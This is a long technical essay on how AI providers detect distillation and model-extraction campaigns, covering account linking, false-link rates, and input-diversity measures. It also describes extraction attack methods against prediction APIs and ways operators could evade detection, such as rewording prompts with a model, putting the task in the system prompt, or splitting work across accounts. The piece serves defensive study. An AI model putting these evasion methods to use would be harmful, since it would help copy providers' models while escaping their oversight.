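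A provider can also start by pooling all requests that share a template, whichever account sent them, and then check what else the accounts have in common. OpenAI's investigation seems to have followed roughly this order, going from an extraction pattern to the users who sent it and then to related prompts. According to unwire.hk, Anthropic found that Alibaba's requests all contained a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, and this method can detect that kind of repeated wording.

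The method has little evidence to use when the prompts come from real users. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers as those of its Kimi chatbot, and trained on them. Such questions are as varied as any chatbot's traffic. Accounts that send six of them a day show neither high volume nor repeated structure in the users' own words, so the provider has to link the accounts by payment, network, metadata and timing.

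### What wrong links cost

The number of possible links grows with the square of the number of accounts. A provider with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million pairs to judge (10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2). If it wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, it makes about 50 false links.

The harm from 50 false links depends on which accounts they join. Suppose the 10,000 accounts include A's 100. About one of the false links will tie an innocent customer to A's group, and that customer may lose access when the provider acts against the group. The other 49 mostly join two ordinary customers whose combined traffic still looks ordinary. But a provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, and the same error rate gives 500,000 false links.

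Somewhat higher error rates make the groups useless. By a standard result about random graphs, if false links fall at random, a single group starts to contain a large share of all accounts once accounts average more than one false link each. With 10,000 accounts, an error rate of one in 10,000 reaches that point. At two in 10,000, about 80% of the accounts are in one group.

A false positive rate that is low enough for flagging single accounts can be far too high for linking pairs of accounts. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards have a false positive rate below 0.1%. Applied to 10,000 accounts, a rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag ten customers. Those accounts form about 50 million pairs, so the same rate applied to pairs would produce about 50,000 false links, enough to connect nearly all the accounts into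 one group.

Requiring more than one kind of evidence quickly reduces the error rate. In an invented example, two accounts with the same operator share a card in one case out of five, and unrelated accounts do so in one out of 100,000. A shared card is then 20,000 times as likely for accounts with one operator. Suppose a shared template is 900 times as likely. If A's accounts are the only linked ones among the 10,000, there are 4,950 true pairs, so the odds that a randomly chosen pair has the same operator are about 1 to 10,100.

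The provider multiplies those odds by the figure for each piece of evidence:

- shared template only: 900 ÷ 10,100, or about 1 to 11 
- shared card only: 20,000 ÷ 10,100, or about 2 to 1
- both: 20,000 × 900 ÷ 10,100, or about 1,800 to 1

A shared prompt template alone is probably a coincidence, and linking accounts by a shared payment card alone is wrong in about a third of cases. Sharing both is convincing evidence of a single operator if the two coincidences are independent, but often they are not. For example, an employer who pays for a team's accounts with one card may also have given the whole team the same prompt.

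### Campuses, offices and resellers

In practice, false links cluster around details that unrelated users innocently share. If 500 students use a campus network with one public address, a rule that links accounts by address creates about 125,000 links between them, far more than the 50 in the random case. A provider can avoid most of these by giving a detail less weight the more accounts share it. An address shared by 500 accounts mostly indicates a large organisation, so it is weaker evidence of a single operator than an address shared by five.

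Universities are hard to judge even with several kinds of evidence. Suppose a lecturer gives 500 students a template and a program that fills it with 80 different combinations for each student. The class sends 40,000 requests from one network in the same hour, with the same wording and software. Their combined traffic could look exactly like A's, even though each student is a separate, honest customer.

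Exempting universities would create a loophole, because Anthropic says operators most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes to set up fraudulent accounts. It has tightened verification for all three. Stricter sign-up checks give a provider better evidence for linking accounts, but they also put off legitimate customers. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to access.

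Some academics publish papers about training models on other companies' outputs. Mediafax describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated and processed them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. This would be a small job for one account and would not require coordination with others.

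Correctly linking accounts to one operator can still lead to the wrong conclusion if the operator is a reseller, because the requests come from many unrelated customers. If one of them is distilling the model, action against the whole group also cuts off the rest. The provider has to look within the group for traffic with a common structure.

A legitimate gateway passes many customers' requests through one account, so the provider should split that account's traffic by end user, if the metadata allows it, before computing anything. From 20 November 2026, OpenAI requires such services to get permission first, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). The rule exempts applications that only build a model into one of their own functions. A register of approved gateways should help a provider give less weight to links that run through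 them and question unlisted intermediaries more closely.

Some buyers of model transcripts never appear in the graph of linked accounts. Anthropic alleged in its September report that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, obtained Claude transcripts from outside data vendors. In that case, linking could at best reveal the vendors' accounts.

### Finding colluders from their queries alone

An operator who varies cards, addresses and software across accounts still has to send queries that serve one purpose. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) tested in *FDINET* whether a provider could use this to find colluding clients of an image classifier. Their detector uses the classifier's internal layers to measure how far each query is from typical training images of the class it is assigned to. Queries produced by the same extraction method tend to deviate from those images in similar ways.

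To compare two clients, the detector runs a two-sample test on the means of their deviations. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true means were equal. When the p-value is above 0.05, the detector classifies the two clients as colluding.

Yao and colleagues simulated a platform with 100 clients who each sent 50,000 queries. Between 2 and 20 of them jointly ran an attack. The detector set aside the clients that looked benign, then compared the others in pairs. It classified over 91% of pairs correctly for each of the six extraction attacks.

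It is unclear what the 91% figure measures, because the paper's formula counts pairs among *N* clients, but elsewhere the paper uses *N* for the colluders alone. If *N* means all clients, a detector that never linked anyone could score higher. A hundred clients form 4,950 pairs, and with 20 colluders only 190 of those pairs collude, so that detector would be right 96% of the time. If *N* means only the colluders, 91% is the share of true links found and does not measure false ones. On either reading, the figure does not establish an error rate anywhere near as low as 50 million pairs would require.

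The test is also poorly suited to small accounts. With few queries, it often misses real differences, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that two accounts are similar. The test could therefore mistake two unrelated light users for colluders. One of A's 100 accounts would need 125 days to send the 50,000 queries each client had in the experiment.

The detector had trouble distinguishing two attacks, Knockoff and ActiveThief, that draw their queries from the same set of images. For the same reason, it might mistake two strangers who download the same public dataset for one operator. The experiments covered only image models, and Yao and colleagues expect the method to extend to language models but leave that for future work. For now, the method is better suited to supporting a link based on other evidence than to establishing one by itself.

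### Privacy, and sharing evidence between providers

The records used to link accounts to one operator can also identify individual people. After Anthropic's February post, PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reported one reader's reaction that the company had in effect announced it could easily de-anonymise its users. The worry has some support, since Anthropic says it traced accounts to individual researchers.

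Linking accounts takes less information than identifying who runs them. A provider can check whether two accounts share a card without knowing whose card it is, by storing and comparing fingerprints of the card numbers computed with a secret key. Identifying the operator requires examining the underlying records, and a provider could limit that to groups whose combined traffic already looks abusive. Linking still intrudes somewhat on privacy, because a graph of shared cards and addresses shows who lives or works together.

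When accounts relay traffic from another service's users, a provider that reads the pooled requests to confirm a campaign is also reading the private messages of people who never became its customers. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that users of the Chinese services did not know their questions went to Claude, and that the forwarded material included working login details for a Russian government database.

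Operators also spread their work over several providers, so each provider's graph may cover only part of a campaign. If A is split evenly between two companies, each sees half the grid fill. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend that providers correlate activity across model companies, cloud platforms and the aggregators that resell their models. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. OpenAI passed its findings on the July campaign to government channels and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that Google is sharing information on such attacks with both companies.

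An *indicator* is a detail that another provider can look for in its own logs, such as a network address or the fixed wording of a template. Sharing a template lets the recipient search for it without learning anything about the customers who sent it. Exact fingerprints match only if both companies separate the template's fixed wording from its slots in the same way. Hashing network addresses before sharing them gives little protection, because IPv4, the older and still common address format, allows only about 4.3 billion values, and a computer can hash them all and find the match.

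Sharing an indicator also spreads any mistake in it. If one company wrongly ties a campus address to a campaign, the students may have trouble with every company that receives the indicator. Recipients also can't tell from the indicator alone whether the activity was permitted. CNAS (2026) notes that some developers, including OpenAI, offer enterprise customers tools for distilling their models. A template that a customer uses with one company's permission may look like part of a campaign to another company that sees only the template. The recipient can reduce both risks by treating a shared indicator as one more piece of link evidence and acting only when the pooled traffic in its own log supports it.

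## Measuring how varied the inputs are

Input diversity can mean the share of requests that are new, the number of templates behind them, or the range of subjects they cover. An account can score high on one and low on another. Account A, the invented account that copies a language model, almost never repeats a prompt, but a program writes all its prompts from one template.

The table defines six measures for an account that sends n requests.

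| Measure | Formula | With more variety it | Computing time grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distinct ratio | Different inputs ÷ n | Rises | n |
| Shannon entropy | −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of requests that carry a given input | Rises | n |
| Template ratio | Different templates ÷ n | Rises | n, plus the work of finding the templates |
| Compression ratio | Size of all the text ÷ its size after compression | Falls | n |
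| Mean pairwise embedding distance | Sum of the distances between all pairs ÷ number of pairs | Rises | n², or n with a shortcut |
| Vendi score | exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by n | Rises | n³, or d²n with embeddings of d numbers |

### Counting whole inputs

The first three measures give these results for the invented accounts. The entropy column assumes that A, B and D send each repeated input exactly twice.

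| Account | Exact distinct ratio | Entropy of inputs (bits) | Template ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (copies a model) | 39,600 ÷ 40,000 = 0.99 | 15.3 | 1 ÷ 40,000 = 0.000025 |
| B (sorts tickets) | 38,000 ÷ 40,000 = 0.95 | 15.2 | 1 ÷ 40,000 = 0.000025 |
| C (evaluates a model) | 1,000 ÷ 8,000 = 0.125 | 10.0 | 5 ÷ 8,000 = about 0.0006 |
| D (develops software) | 570 ÷ 600 = 0.95 | 9.1 | 300 ÷ 600 = 0.5 |
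| E (seeks a fooling image) | 20,000 ÷ 20,000 = 1.0 | 14.3 | None |

C is legitimate, but its exact distinct ratio stands out from the others. If the provider compares each input together with its parameters, C's ratio rises to 1.0, because C never runs a prompt twice with the same parameters.

Entropy also depends on how evenly the requests are spread over the inputs. Suppose another account sends one test message 7,001 times a day and 999 other prompts once each. Its distinct ratio is 0.125, the same as C's, but its entropy is only 1.8 bits, compared with 10.0 for C. Low entropy and a low ratio together suggest a single repeated message, such as an automatic check that the service is running.

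The highest possible entropy for n requests is log₂ n. D has the lowest entropy of the five accounts only because it sends the fewest requests. Dividing by log₂ n corrects most of this effect. The result is above 0.98 for every account except C, which scores 0.77. The exact distinct ratio shows much the same pattern.

To count different inputs exactly, the provider has to store a hash of each one. At 8 bytes per hash, that takes about 320 kilobytes for account A, and about 320 gigabytes for a million accounts like it. *HyperLogLog* estimates the count in a small, fixed amount of memory. It treats each hash as a string of random bits, uses the first few to assign the input to one of many registers, and records in that register the longest run of zeros seen at the start of the remaining bits. Long runs are rare, so a long one indicates many different inputs. Repeated inputs don't change the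 estimate, because the same input always has the same hash.

With 16,384 registers, HyperLogLog takes 12 kilobytes and has a typical error of 0.8%. For account A, that is an error of about 320 on a count of 39,600. The estimate is accurate enough to separate A from C, but not to show whether A repeated 400 requests or none. HyperLogLog is most useful when the provider links several accounts to one operator, because taking the largest value in each register across those accounts estimates the distinct count for the whole group without a second pass through the logs.

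### Finding the templates

The provider has to find the templates before it can compute a template ratio. One approach is *log-template mining*, which engineers developed to sort messages in system logs. The program compares each new message word by word with the templates it already has. If enough words match one of them, the program assigns the message to that template and turns the positions that differ into slots. Otherwise, it creates a new template from the message.

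Account A might send the prompts "Write a quiz about photosynthesis for a retired nurse" and "Write a poem about inflation for a young farmer". Five of the nine words (56%) match. With a threshold of 50%, the program merges the prompts into "Write a … about … for a … …".

Slot values of different lengths make prompts from the same template harder to match. "Write a quiz about the French Revolution for a retired nurse" has eleven words, so the words after "about" don't line up with those in prompts of other lengths. A program that only compares prompts of equal length would split A's single template into several, which would raise A's template ratio but leave it far below D's. Aligning the prompts on their shared words avoids the split but takes more computing time.

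Another approach is *shingling*, which breaks a text into overlapping runs of words, called shingles. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the total number of distinct shingles in the two texts. Shingling works well on prompts that repeat a long instruction and change only a few words. If two prompts have the same 100 words followed by five words that differ, they share 98 of 108 three-word shingles, a similarity of 0.91.

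Comparing three-word runs works badly on the short prompts above, which share none, so their similarity is zero. It can also miss account B. If B's instruction and each ticket are 100 words long, two of its requests have a similarity of only 0.33. The provider can avoid this problem by comparing only the opening words of each prompt, provided the fixed text comes first.

Account A's 40,000 requests form about 800 million pairs, too many to compare routinely. *MinHash* reduces the work. The program hashes all of a text's shingles with one hash function and keeps only the smallest result. The chance that two texts have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity, so repeating this with 128 different hash functions gives 128 numbers that can represent the text. The program divides these numbers into 16 bands of eight and compares only texts that match in at least one whole band.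 Two texts with a similarity of 0.9 are almost certain to be compared, while two with a similarity of 0.5 have a 6% chance.

An operator can defeat both methods by having a language model reword each prompt, but the reworded prompts may still share a detectable grammatical pattern. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) defines templates as sequences of parts of speech, such as verb, article, noun, preposition, noun. "Write a quiz about photosynthesis" and "Compose a poem about inflation" both fit that sequence. Many unrelated English sentences also fit it, so a provider would need to know how often such patterns recur in ordinary prompts before drawing conclusions from them.

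A provider that keeps only hashes for privacy can still look for shared wording if it hashes small pieces of text. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied traffic on Alibaba's cloud without access to any customer's text. The collection system hashed every four consecutive tokens, adding a secret random value to make the hashes hard for outsiders to reverse. Two prompts that begin with the same instruction therefore share their first hashes.

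### Measuring wording and meaning

**Compression ratio.** Compression programs such as gzip replace repeated text with a reference to its earlier appearance, so repetitive text shrinks more. The first of A's prompts above takes 53 characters, or 424 bits. Identifying one of A's 40,000 possible prompts takes only 15.3 bits, so a perfect compressor with the template built in could shrink the text by a factor of about 28. Gzip would shrink it much less, but A's text should still compress far better than B's if B's customers write long tickets in their own words. Compression can thus separate two accounts with the same template ratio.

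Gzip only matches text against the previous 32 kilobytes, so the order of the requests affects the result. If account C runs each prompt eight times in a row, gzip finds every repeat. If C runs all 1,000 prompts under one setting before moving to the next, each repeat of a 200-character prompt comes about 200 kilobytes after the previous copy, and gzip misses it.

Published thresholds also need care because some researchers invert the ratio. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes it in the introduction as compressed size over original size, but its formula divides original size by compressed size, so a high value means repetitive text. In *SPA* (2026), which compares ways of generating training text, a low value means repetitive text.

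**Mean pairwise embedding distance** can pick up reworded prompts on one subject, because an embedding represents the meaning of an input as well as its words. Comparing every pair is slow. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimated that two scores of this general type, which compare texts directly, would take 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions.

If the provider measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, it can compute the mean distance in one pass through the data, without comparing every pair. It scales every embedding to length 1 and adds all n embeddings into one vector S. The mean similarity is then (|S|² − n) ÷ (n(n − 1)), and the mean distance is 1 minus that.

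The average has a weakness that speed does not cure. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out that it becomes less sensitive as diversity increases. Suppose an account's requests fall into equal groups, with inputs identical inside a group and unrelated across groups:

| Groups | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 300 | 0.997 | 300 |

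An account with 20 subjects and one with 300 are hard to tell apart by the average.

Friedman and Dieng designed the **Vendi score** to behave like a count. It is based on the way ecologists measure a population's diversity, as an effective number of species. A forest dominated by one tree species has a lower effective number than a forest with the same species in equal shares.

To compute the score, the provider fills an n × n table with the similarity of every pair of inputs, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and divides each entry by n. The table's *eigenvalues* are n numbers that add up to 1 and show how its content is split among independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy. For two inputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s) ÷ 2 and (1 − s) ÷ 2, so the score is 2 if the inputs are unrelated, about 1.2 if their similarity is 0.9, and 1 if they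 are identical.

Repeating every input the same number of times leaves the Vendi score unchanged. Account C's 8,000 requests therefore score the same as its 1,000 prompts sent once each, which avoids the false alarm that C causes under the exact distinct ratio. Account E looks fully varied under the exact distinct ratio, which is 1.0, but its Vendi score is close to the minimum of 1 if the similarity measure recognises its pictures as near-copies of one photograph.

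Finding the eigenvalues takes time proportional to n³, or about 64 trillion steps for account A. If the similarity is computed from embeddings of d numbers, Friedman and Dieng reduce this to d²n, or about 6 billion steps when d is 384. With such embeddings the score can't exceed d, so when d is 384 it doesn't distinguish an account with 400 unrelated subjects from one with 4,000.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of versions that differ in order, which sets how much weight common items get. The infinite-order version is the most sensitive to duplicates, while low-order versions respond more to rare items. The choice matters to a provider when an operator adds cover traffic. Suppose half of an account's requests are practically identical and the other half are divided evenly among 100 unrelated subjects. The standard score is 20, which looks fairly varied,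 but the infinite-order score is 2 because it depends only on the largest eigenvalue.

Errors in embeddings affect every measure based on them. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *InstCache*, tested a cache that reuses an old answer when a new question has a similar embedding. Even with a high similarity threshold, about 30% of the matches paired questions that needed different answers. One example paired "how to create blog post" with a request for help with a blog site. Such an error makes a cache return the wrong answer, but it matters less to a provider that only wants to know whether an account keeps to one subject.

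### Why published recipes disagree

Detection recipes differ on whether very varied or very similar inputs are a warning sign. mukul975's *detecting-model-extraction-attacks skill* flags a customer with more than 100 requests if over 90% of the inputs are different and over 80% of the requests ask for full probabilities. Security Arsenal's *Industrial-Scale AI Distillation* (2026) recommends looking for "low prompt entropy (highly similar inputs)".

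Neither recipe comes with test results, and both make mistakes on the invented accounts. A, B, D and E all meet the first recipe's criteria for volume and variety, but the recipe then misses A because A requests text without probabilities. Security Arsenal's published code flags accounts with more than 1,000 requests and an average of more than 500 output tokens, without computing entropy. It would therefore catch A for the length of its answers if the log line shown earlier is typical.

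Anthropic's account of the campaigns against Claude describes both directions better. It lists "highly repetitive structures" among the hallmarks of distillation, but also says that one aim was to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for training by trial and error. Both can be true of the same campaign. The prompts differ because an operator gains little from paying twice for the same answer, but they share wording because a program generates them. The first recipe counts whole inputs, which gives A a ratio of 0.99, while the second uses templates, which gives A a ratio of 0.000025.

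A and B both have a high exact distinct ratio and a low template ratio, as does any program that applies one instruction to a stream of documents. Using both ratios describes A better than using either alone, but it doesn't distinguish A from B. To do that, the provider has to look at what fills the template's slots. A fills them with combinations of values from short lists, while B fills them with free text from tickets.

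Some operators do pay to send the same prompt more than once. A language model with its randomness setting above zero can answer one prompt in many ways, so the operator can collect several answers and train on the best. If A asked for eight answers to each of 5,000 prompts in separate requests, its exact distinct ratio would be 0.125, the same as C's.

The range of subjects is no more reliable. According to ITmedia's *「中国AIがClaudeやGPTから数十億トークン抽出」 米当局が暴いた「知識蒸留」の実態* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory describes collection focused on specific fields, with thousands to millions of queries in each over days to months. That should produce a low Vendi score. But the campaign to copy Gemini's reasoning would have scored high, because it stood out partly for its wide variety of tasks.

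### The effect of volume

All the ratios above depend on how many requests the provider counts. Suppose an operator has the same 40,000 possible prompts as A but picks one at random for each request instead of working through the list. If there are N possible inputs and n random requests, the expected number of different inputs is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ)

The part in the inner brackets is the chance that one request misses a given input. Raised to the power n, it is the chance that all of them miss it. With N = 40,000:

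| Requests | Expected different inputs | Exact distinct ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 398 | 0.995 |
| 4,000 | 3,807 | 0.95 |
| 40,000 | 25,285 | 0.63 |
| 400,000 | 39,998 | 0.10 |

The operator does the same thing in every row, but a rule that flags ratios above 0.9 catches only the first two rows, and a rule that flags ratios below 0.2 catches only the last. If the operator splits the work among 100 accounts, each account falls in the first row instead of the third. Volume affects the template ratio even more directly, since an account that uses one template has a ratio of 0.1 after ten requests and 0.001 after a thousand.

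The provider can correct for this by comparing accounts at an equal sample size. Ecologists call this *rarefaction* and use it to compare the number of species in large and small collections. The provider draws the same number of requests at random from each account, counts the different inputs or templates, and averages the counts over several draws. It can also calculate the expected count directly. In a sample of m requests out of n, an input that occurs k times is missing with probability C(n − k, m) ÷ C(n, m), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Subtracting this probability from 1 for each different input and adding the results gives the expected number of different inputs.

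Account D sends 600 requests, so 600 is the largest sample that suits all five accounts:

| Account | Exact ratio, full day | Exact ratio, 600 requests | Template ratio, full day | Template ratio, 600 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.000025 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.000025 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.77 | 0.0006 | 0.008 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.00 | None | None |

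At equal size, D's inputs repeat more than B's, although their full-day ratios looked the same. C no longer looks extreme. D's template ratio is 20,000 times that of A and B over the full day, but 300 times at equal size. It is 800 times C's over the full day and 60 times at equal size, which is still more than enough to tell C and D apart.

The sample has to be random. If C runs each prompt eight times in a row, its first 600 requests contain only 75 prompts and the ratio is 0.125 again. Sampling also discards information. The ratio's slow fall in the table of random draws is evidence that an operator is working from a limited list, and that fall isn't visible in a sample of 600 requests. A provider can keep both numbers, using the equal-sized sample to compare accounts and the full count to study one account over time.

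Text length similarly distorts the wording measures. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compared 500 news articles with their first three sentences. The full articles had a higher compression ratio, 2.62 against 2.37, which would normally mean more repetition. After the researchers cut all the texts to equal length, both ratios were 2.27. *SPA* also compares texts of equal length, cutting each to exactly 100 words, and uses 105 texts for each method and source article.

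### How varied ordinary traffic is

Ordinary customers of language models rarely repeat common inputs. Zou and colleagues found that, after filtering, only 3.7% of opening messages were repeats in WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. The most frequent message appeared 3,551 times and the second most frequent only 155 times. A high exact distinct ratio is therefore normal for chat traffic and is weak evidence of abuse.

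However, the researchers removed identical messages from the same network address, as well as messages such as "hi" and "test" that drew very short answers. A provider that looks at one account would see those repeats, so its ratios will be lower.

Counting queries with similar meanings raises the figure somewhat. *SCALM* (2024) found that the answer to an earlier, similar query could be reused for 7.5% of the queries in LMSYS, a collection of real conversations, and 4.5% of those in another collection, MOSS. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports generally high duplication within each month on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, whether measured by exact match or by embedding similarity. These rates differ, so each service needs its own baseline.

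Shared wording is much more common than shared questions. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) removed near-duplicates from the English part of WildChat, which cut the number of conversations by 20%, from 478,498 to 384,336. Those conversations were with a free chatbot, and customers who call a model from their own programs repeat far more text.

Most measurements of input diversity come from research on *prefix caching*, in which a provider saves the model's intermediate work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another request begins with the same text. Wang and colleagues found that an unlimited cache could have supplied 54% of this work for requests from programs and 62% for chatbots and similar services. In the program traffic, 97% of the reuse came from requests that did not continue an earlier conversation. The researchers explain that programmers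 write a fixed system prompt, the standing instruction that tells the model how to behave, into their software. *DualMap* (2026) reports that 76% of requests in a collection of tool and agent traffic shared at least half of their prompt with an earlier request, compared with 48% for conversations.

In Nixon and colleagues' data, most requests reused either almost none or almost all of their opening text. Most users reused little, and a smaller group reused a lot. A low template ratio is therefore unusual among customers overall but normal for one that runs an automated application, which is another reason to compare accounts within a tier.

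Wang and colleagues also found that customers rarely shared opening text. They suggest that customers write their own system prompts rather than copying them from public libraries. If other platforms are similar, a low template ratio within one account means little, and finding the same template in two accounts is better evidence that one operator runs both than the popularity of tutorials might suggest.

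A provider that runs a prefix cache already records how much of each prompt came from it, but using this number to measure variety would flag the wrong account, B. B's requests score high because they all begin with the same instruction. A's would score zero because they differ from the third word on and, at around 11 tokens, are shorter than the 16-token blocks that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, caches by default.

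### Innocent causes of low variety

Different causes of repetition affect different measures, and the provider can correct for most of them before comparing accounts. *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (2026) lists long system prompts, worked examples in the prompt, and conversation or agent history as common reasons that requests begin the same way.

| Cause | Measures it distorts | Correction |
|---|---|---|
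| System prompt or worked examples | Template ratio, compression, embedding distance, Vendi score | Measure the customer's variable text separately |
| Conversation or agent history, resent with each request | Compression, embedding distance, Vendi score | Use only the newest message |
| Retries after an error | Exact distinct ratio, entropy | Count a failed request and its retries once |
| Monitoring messages | Exact distinct ratio, entropy | Set aside the most frequent input |
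| Evaluation under several settings | Exact distinct ratio, entropy | Compare inputs together with their parameters |

Monitoring can greatly lower a small account's exact distinct ratio. If account D's software sends the same test message once a minute, it adds 1,440 requests a day to D's 600. The ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.28, although D's other requests haven't changed.

Operators can also use these corrections to avoid detection. If the provider excludes system prompts from the measurement, an operator can put the whole task there and leave only a word or two in the message. The provider is safer computing each measure with and without the correction and investigating accounts where the results differ sharply.

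### Can prompts written by a machine look human?

Comparing collections of training prompts gives some idea of how machine-written prompts differ from human ones. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* measured five such collections, first whole and then cut to equal size and length. Unnatural Instructions, which a language model wrote with almost no human labour, was the most repetitive both times, with compression ratios of 4.2 and 6.0. Alpaca, also written by a model, had ratios of 3.1 and 3.3. Dolly, written by people, had the lowest ratio when the collections were whole (2.6), but only the third lowest after they were cut (2.8).

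Alpaca's ratio was higher than those of all three human-written collections both times, but the most repetitive of the three was close behind, at 2.9 and then 2.8. Because the gap is so narrow, a single threshold probably can't be used to determine reliably whether people or a model wrote a new set of prompts. The strong repetition in Unnatural Instructions comes from how its makers generated it, and a more careful operator could produce more varied prompts.

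Naous and colleagues compared the vocabulary of real users with that of models imitating them. They took 2,000 opening messages from each source and measured the share of words that were unique when they compared messages in pairs. Real users scored 94%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 74% when told to play a user, so an operator who simply asks a chatbot to invent prompts may leave a detectable pattern. But a small, publicly released model that the researchers trained on real conversations to imitate users scored 95%. An operator who uses such a model therefore can't be expected to stand out by a narrow vocabulary, though the test covered only single words in opening messages, and other measures might still find a difference.

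## Recognising queries laid out on a grid

The hypothetical accounts A (a model thief) and B (a ticket sorter) match in volume and template ratio and differ only in what fills their templates' slots. A provider can measure that difference by calculating what share of the possible combinations of its slot values each account has sent.

### Why attackers vary inputs in order

One systematic way to learn how a model maps inputs to outputs is to change one feature of the input at a time and observe the output. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes how a spammer could do this to a spam filter. It studies *linear classifiers*, which multiply each feature of a message by a weight, add up the results, and classify the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer needs to find only the smallest change that gets a message through, which doesn't require a copy of the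 filter.

Their method for numeric features starts from one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. The spammer changes the features of the blocked message one by one to match the other message until the filter's verdict flips. The last feature changed must therefore have a nonzero weight. The spammer then finds the exact point of the flip by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, steps back a fixed distance, and measures how far each of the other features has to move to flip the verdict again. The less a feature has to move, the larger its weight.

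Words are either present or absent, so there is no distance to measure. Lowd and Meek tested real spam filters by starting with a legitimate message and editing it step by step towards the spam message, keeping each edit that still got through. With a vocabulary of 23,000 words, a typical run took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against another. Using only the 1,000 most common words reduced these totals to 25,000 and 10,000. Each test message differed from the last version that got through by at most three words.

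Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, set out to copy models outright. Their simplest target was a *logistic regression*, which turns a weighted sum of d inputs into a probability p:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker knows the inputs and receives p, so each query gives one linear equation. There are d weights and one constant, b, so d + 1 queries are enough if no equation follows from the others. Suppose a model with one input returns 0.5 when x is 0 and 0.73 when x is 1. The first answer shows that b is 0, and the second shows that w is about 1.

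Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. They chose the inputs at random, so the attack leaves no grid in the log, and 41 requests would not stand out in any account's traffic. They used the same approach to copy a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters almost perfectly in 11,125 queries.

A *decision tree* sorts inputs by a series of comparisons, such as whether a size is above 40, and gives the same answer to all inputs that reach the same end point, or leaf. In one of the paper's examples, an input with size 50 and colour red reaches one leaf. The attacker keeps the colour fixed, tries sizes 0 and 100, and gets answers that differ from the first. By repeatedly halving the intervals between these sizes and 50, the attacker finds that the leaf covers sizes from 40 to 60. Next, the attacker fixes the size and tries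 every other colour, then repeats the process from each new leaf.

Copying a decision tree with 26 leaves on BigML, a commercial prediction service, took 1,722 queries. It took 1,150 when the attackers left some features blank, which the service allowed.

### Why a full grid is rare for numeric models

A full grid tries every combination of chosen values. With 10 values for each of 6 features, that takes a million queries, whereas extracting a logistic regression with six inputs takes seven. Adding a seventh feature to the grid raises its total to ten million.

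When the API returns only labels, attackers can also use a method that needs fewer queries, which Tramèr and colleagues call *adaptive retraining*. The attacker sends some random inputs, trains a rough copy on the answers, and then sends the inputs the copy is least certain about. The queries therefore gather near the boundary between classes, where answers are most informative. For linear models, this took 827 queries on average to produce a copy that agreed with the original on over 99% of test inputs. Lowd and Meek's search needed about 2,050, although it was the most efficient method for attackers who could send that many.

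| Method | What the API returns | Queries | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid, 10 levels of 6 features | Anything | 1,000,000 | Few values, even gaps, small steps |
| Solving equations for a logistic regression | Probability | 41 on average | None |
| Mapping a tree with 26 leaves | Label and confidence | 1,150 to 1,722 | One feature changes at a time |
| Lowd and Meek's search on linear models | Label | About 2,050 on average | One feature changes at a time |
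| Adaptive retraining on linear models | Label | 827 on average | Queries gather near the boundary |

A complete numeric grid is therefore a poor way to steal a model unless the model has very few inputs or the attacker doesn't care about the cost.

With a language model, the operator uses a grid for a different reason, which is to spread the training examples evenly over the chosen topics and tasks. Nobody can list all possible texts, so the operator writes a template with a few slots, lists a few values for each, and fills the slots in every combination. Anthropic reported repeated variations of one prompt, which fit this method, but it does not say how the variations filled the slots or how many combinations were missing.

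### Testing numeric inputs

Suppose a company sells access to a credit-scoring model with six numeric inputs, including age and income. The company can run three tests on each account's requests.

Counting the distinct values of each feature can reveal a grid. On a ten-level grid, each feature takes only ten values, however many requests the account sends. In a large log, real incomes would take thousands of distinct values, but real ages never would, so the provider has to compare each feature's count with the count from the same number of requests in reference traffic.

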